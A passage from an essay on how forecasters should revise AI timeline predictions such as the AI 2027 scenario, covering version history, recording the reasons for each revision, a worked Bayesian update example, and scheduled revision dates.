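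The old version should stay available, with its date. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Lifland explained that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the authors started writing. By publication their medians were later than the scenario's timeline, so a reader with only the final text could easily have misread what they believed. The faulty graph is another reason to keep old versions, because quietly replacing it would have made progress on coding appear to be exactly on schedule.

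Each revision should also record whether the result changed because of new evidence, an added condition or a corrected mistake. The move to 2027 in November came from new evidence about Anthropic. If a revision next year assumes an eight-month halt and moves the date to 2028, the change will come from the added condition and not from a new view of the technology. Without this record, critics may treat an added condition as an admission of error, and an author may present a correction as a response to new evidence.

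How far to revise depends on how surprising the evidence was and on what the alternatives predicted. Kokotajlo's August model gave less than a 4% chance of the speed-up inferred in November. Suppose a forecaster had put 80% of their trust in that model and 20% in a faster one that gave the speed-up a 30% chance. With 4% for the first model, their trust in the faster one should rise to 65% (0.06 / (0.06 + 0.032)). But this calculation treats the speed-up as an established fact, and METR's own range starts at 1.3, so the forecaster should revise by less than that.

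It also makes sense to set revision dates in advance, perhaps every three months, and to add an extra revision whenever an indicator crosses its threshold. An author who revises only when the news seems important tends to notice news that supports what they already think.
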